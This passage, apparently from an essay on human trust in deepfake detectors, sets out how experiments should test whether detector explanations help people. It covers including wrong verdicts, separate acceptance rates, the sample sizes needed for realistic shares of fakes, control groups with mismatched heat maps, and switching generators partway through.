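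The Ukrainian fact-checkers also said that, in their experience, AI handles the easy cases that people could settle anyway and fails on the hard ones where they need help. If this is also true of detectors, published accuracy figures are too optimistic for professionals, who have little reason to upload an obviously fake picture. A detector that is right 90% of the time on a benchmark might be right much less often on the files an investigator receives.

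### What a proper test needs

Researchers testing whether explanations help people use a detector need to include wrong verdicts, which the caricature studies lacked. They also need to report how often people accept right verdicts (*r*) and wrong ones (*w*), separately for "fake" and "real" verdicts. In the false-positive experiment, people followed "real" verdicts more readily than "fake" ones in every condition, which a combined rate would not show.

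Participants should also make the actual decision that researchers want to study. Predicting a detector's verdict or rating its heat map is only a substitute task. Spillner and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2020) in which neither results on substitute tasks nor people's opinions of the explanations predicted results on actual decisions. In a study of journalists, researchers should record what people check after they see the verdict, since the final answer won't show whether a journalist cancelled a planned phone call because of it.

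Studies that use a realistic share of fakes need many participants. Suppose each participant judges 100 items, of which five are fake, and the detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. Each participant would see roughly four correct "fake" verdicts, five wrong ones, 90 correct "real" verdicts and one missed fake. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in how often people accept wrong "fake" verdicts, researchers would need about 1,560 such verdicts per group, which means more than 300 participants per group even if we treat every judgment as independent. Detecting the same rise for missed fakes would take about 1,560 participants per group, because each person sees only one.

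These numbers help explain why researchers so often show equal numbers of real and fake items, and why some make the detector wrong half the time. A practical compromise is to run two experiments. The first would include many detector errors, to measure *r* and *w* precisely. The second would use realistic proportions and fewer measurements, to check whether people still behave the same way. They may not, because people in Josephs and colleagues' first study missed many more ordinary deepfakes when fakes were rare.

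The choice of comparison groups matters as much as the items. One group should see the verdict alone, and another should see the verdict with a plain statement of the detector's accuracy, which is easier to provide than an explanation and sometimes works as well. A third should see explanations that belong to other pictures, such as a heat map made for a different face. If mismatched maps persuade people as well as the right ones do, people are responding to the presence of a map rather than to what it shows. Lai and Tan found a partial effect of this kind when they highlighted random words.

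Finally, the generator should change halfway through. Participants would first see fakes of a kind the detector was trained on and then, without being told, fakes from a generator that was not in its training data. They would get no feedback, since most users get none, so the explanations would be the main sign that the detector had started to fail. If the explanations work as a warning, people should accept fewer of the wrong verdicts in the second half while still accepting most of the right ones. If the explanations stay just as fluent and the maps just as red, people will probably agree with the detector as often as before.
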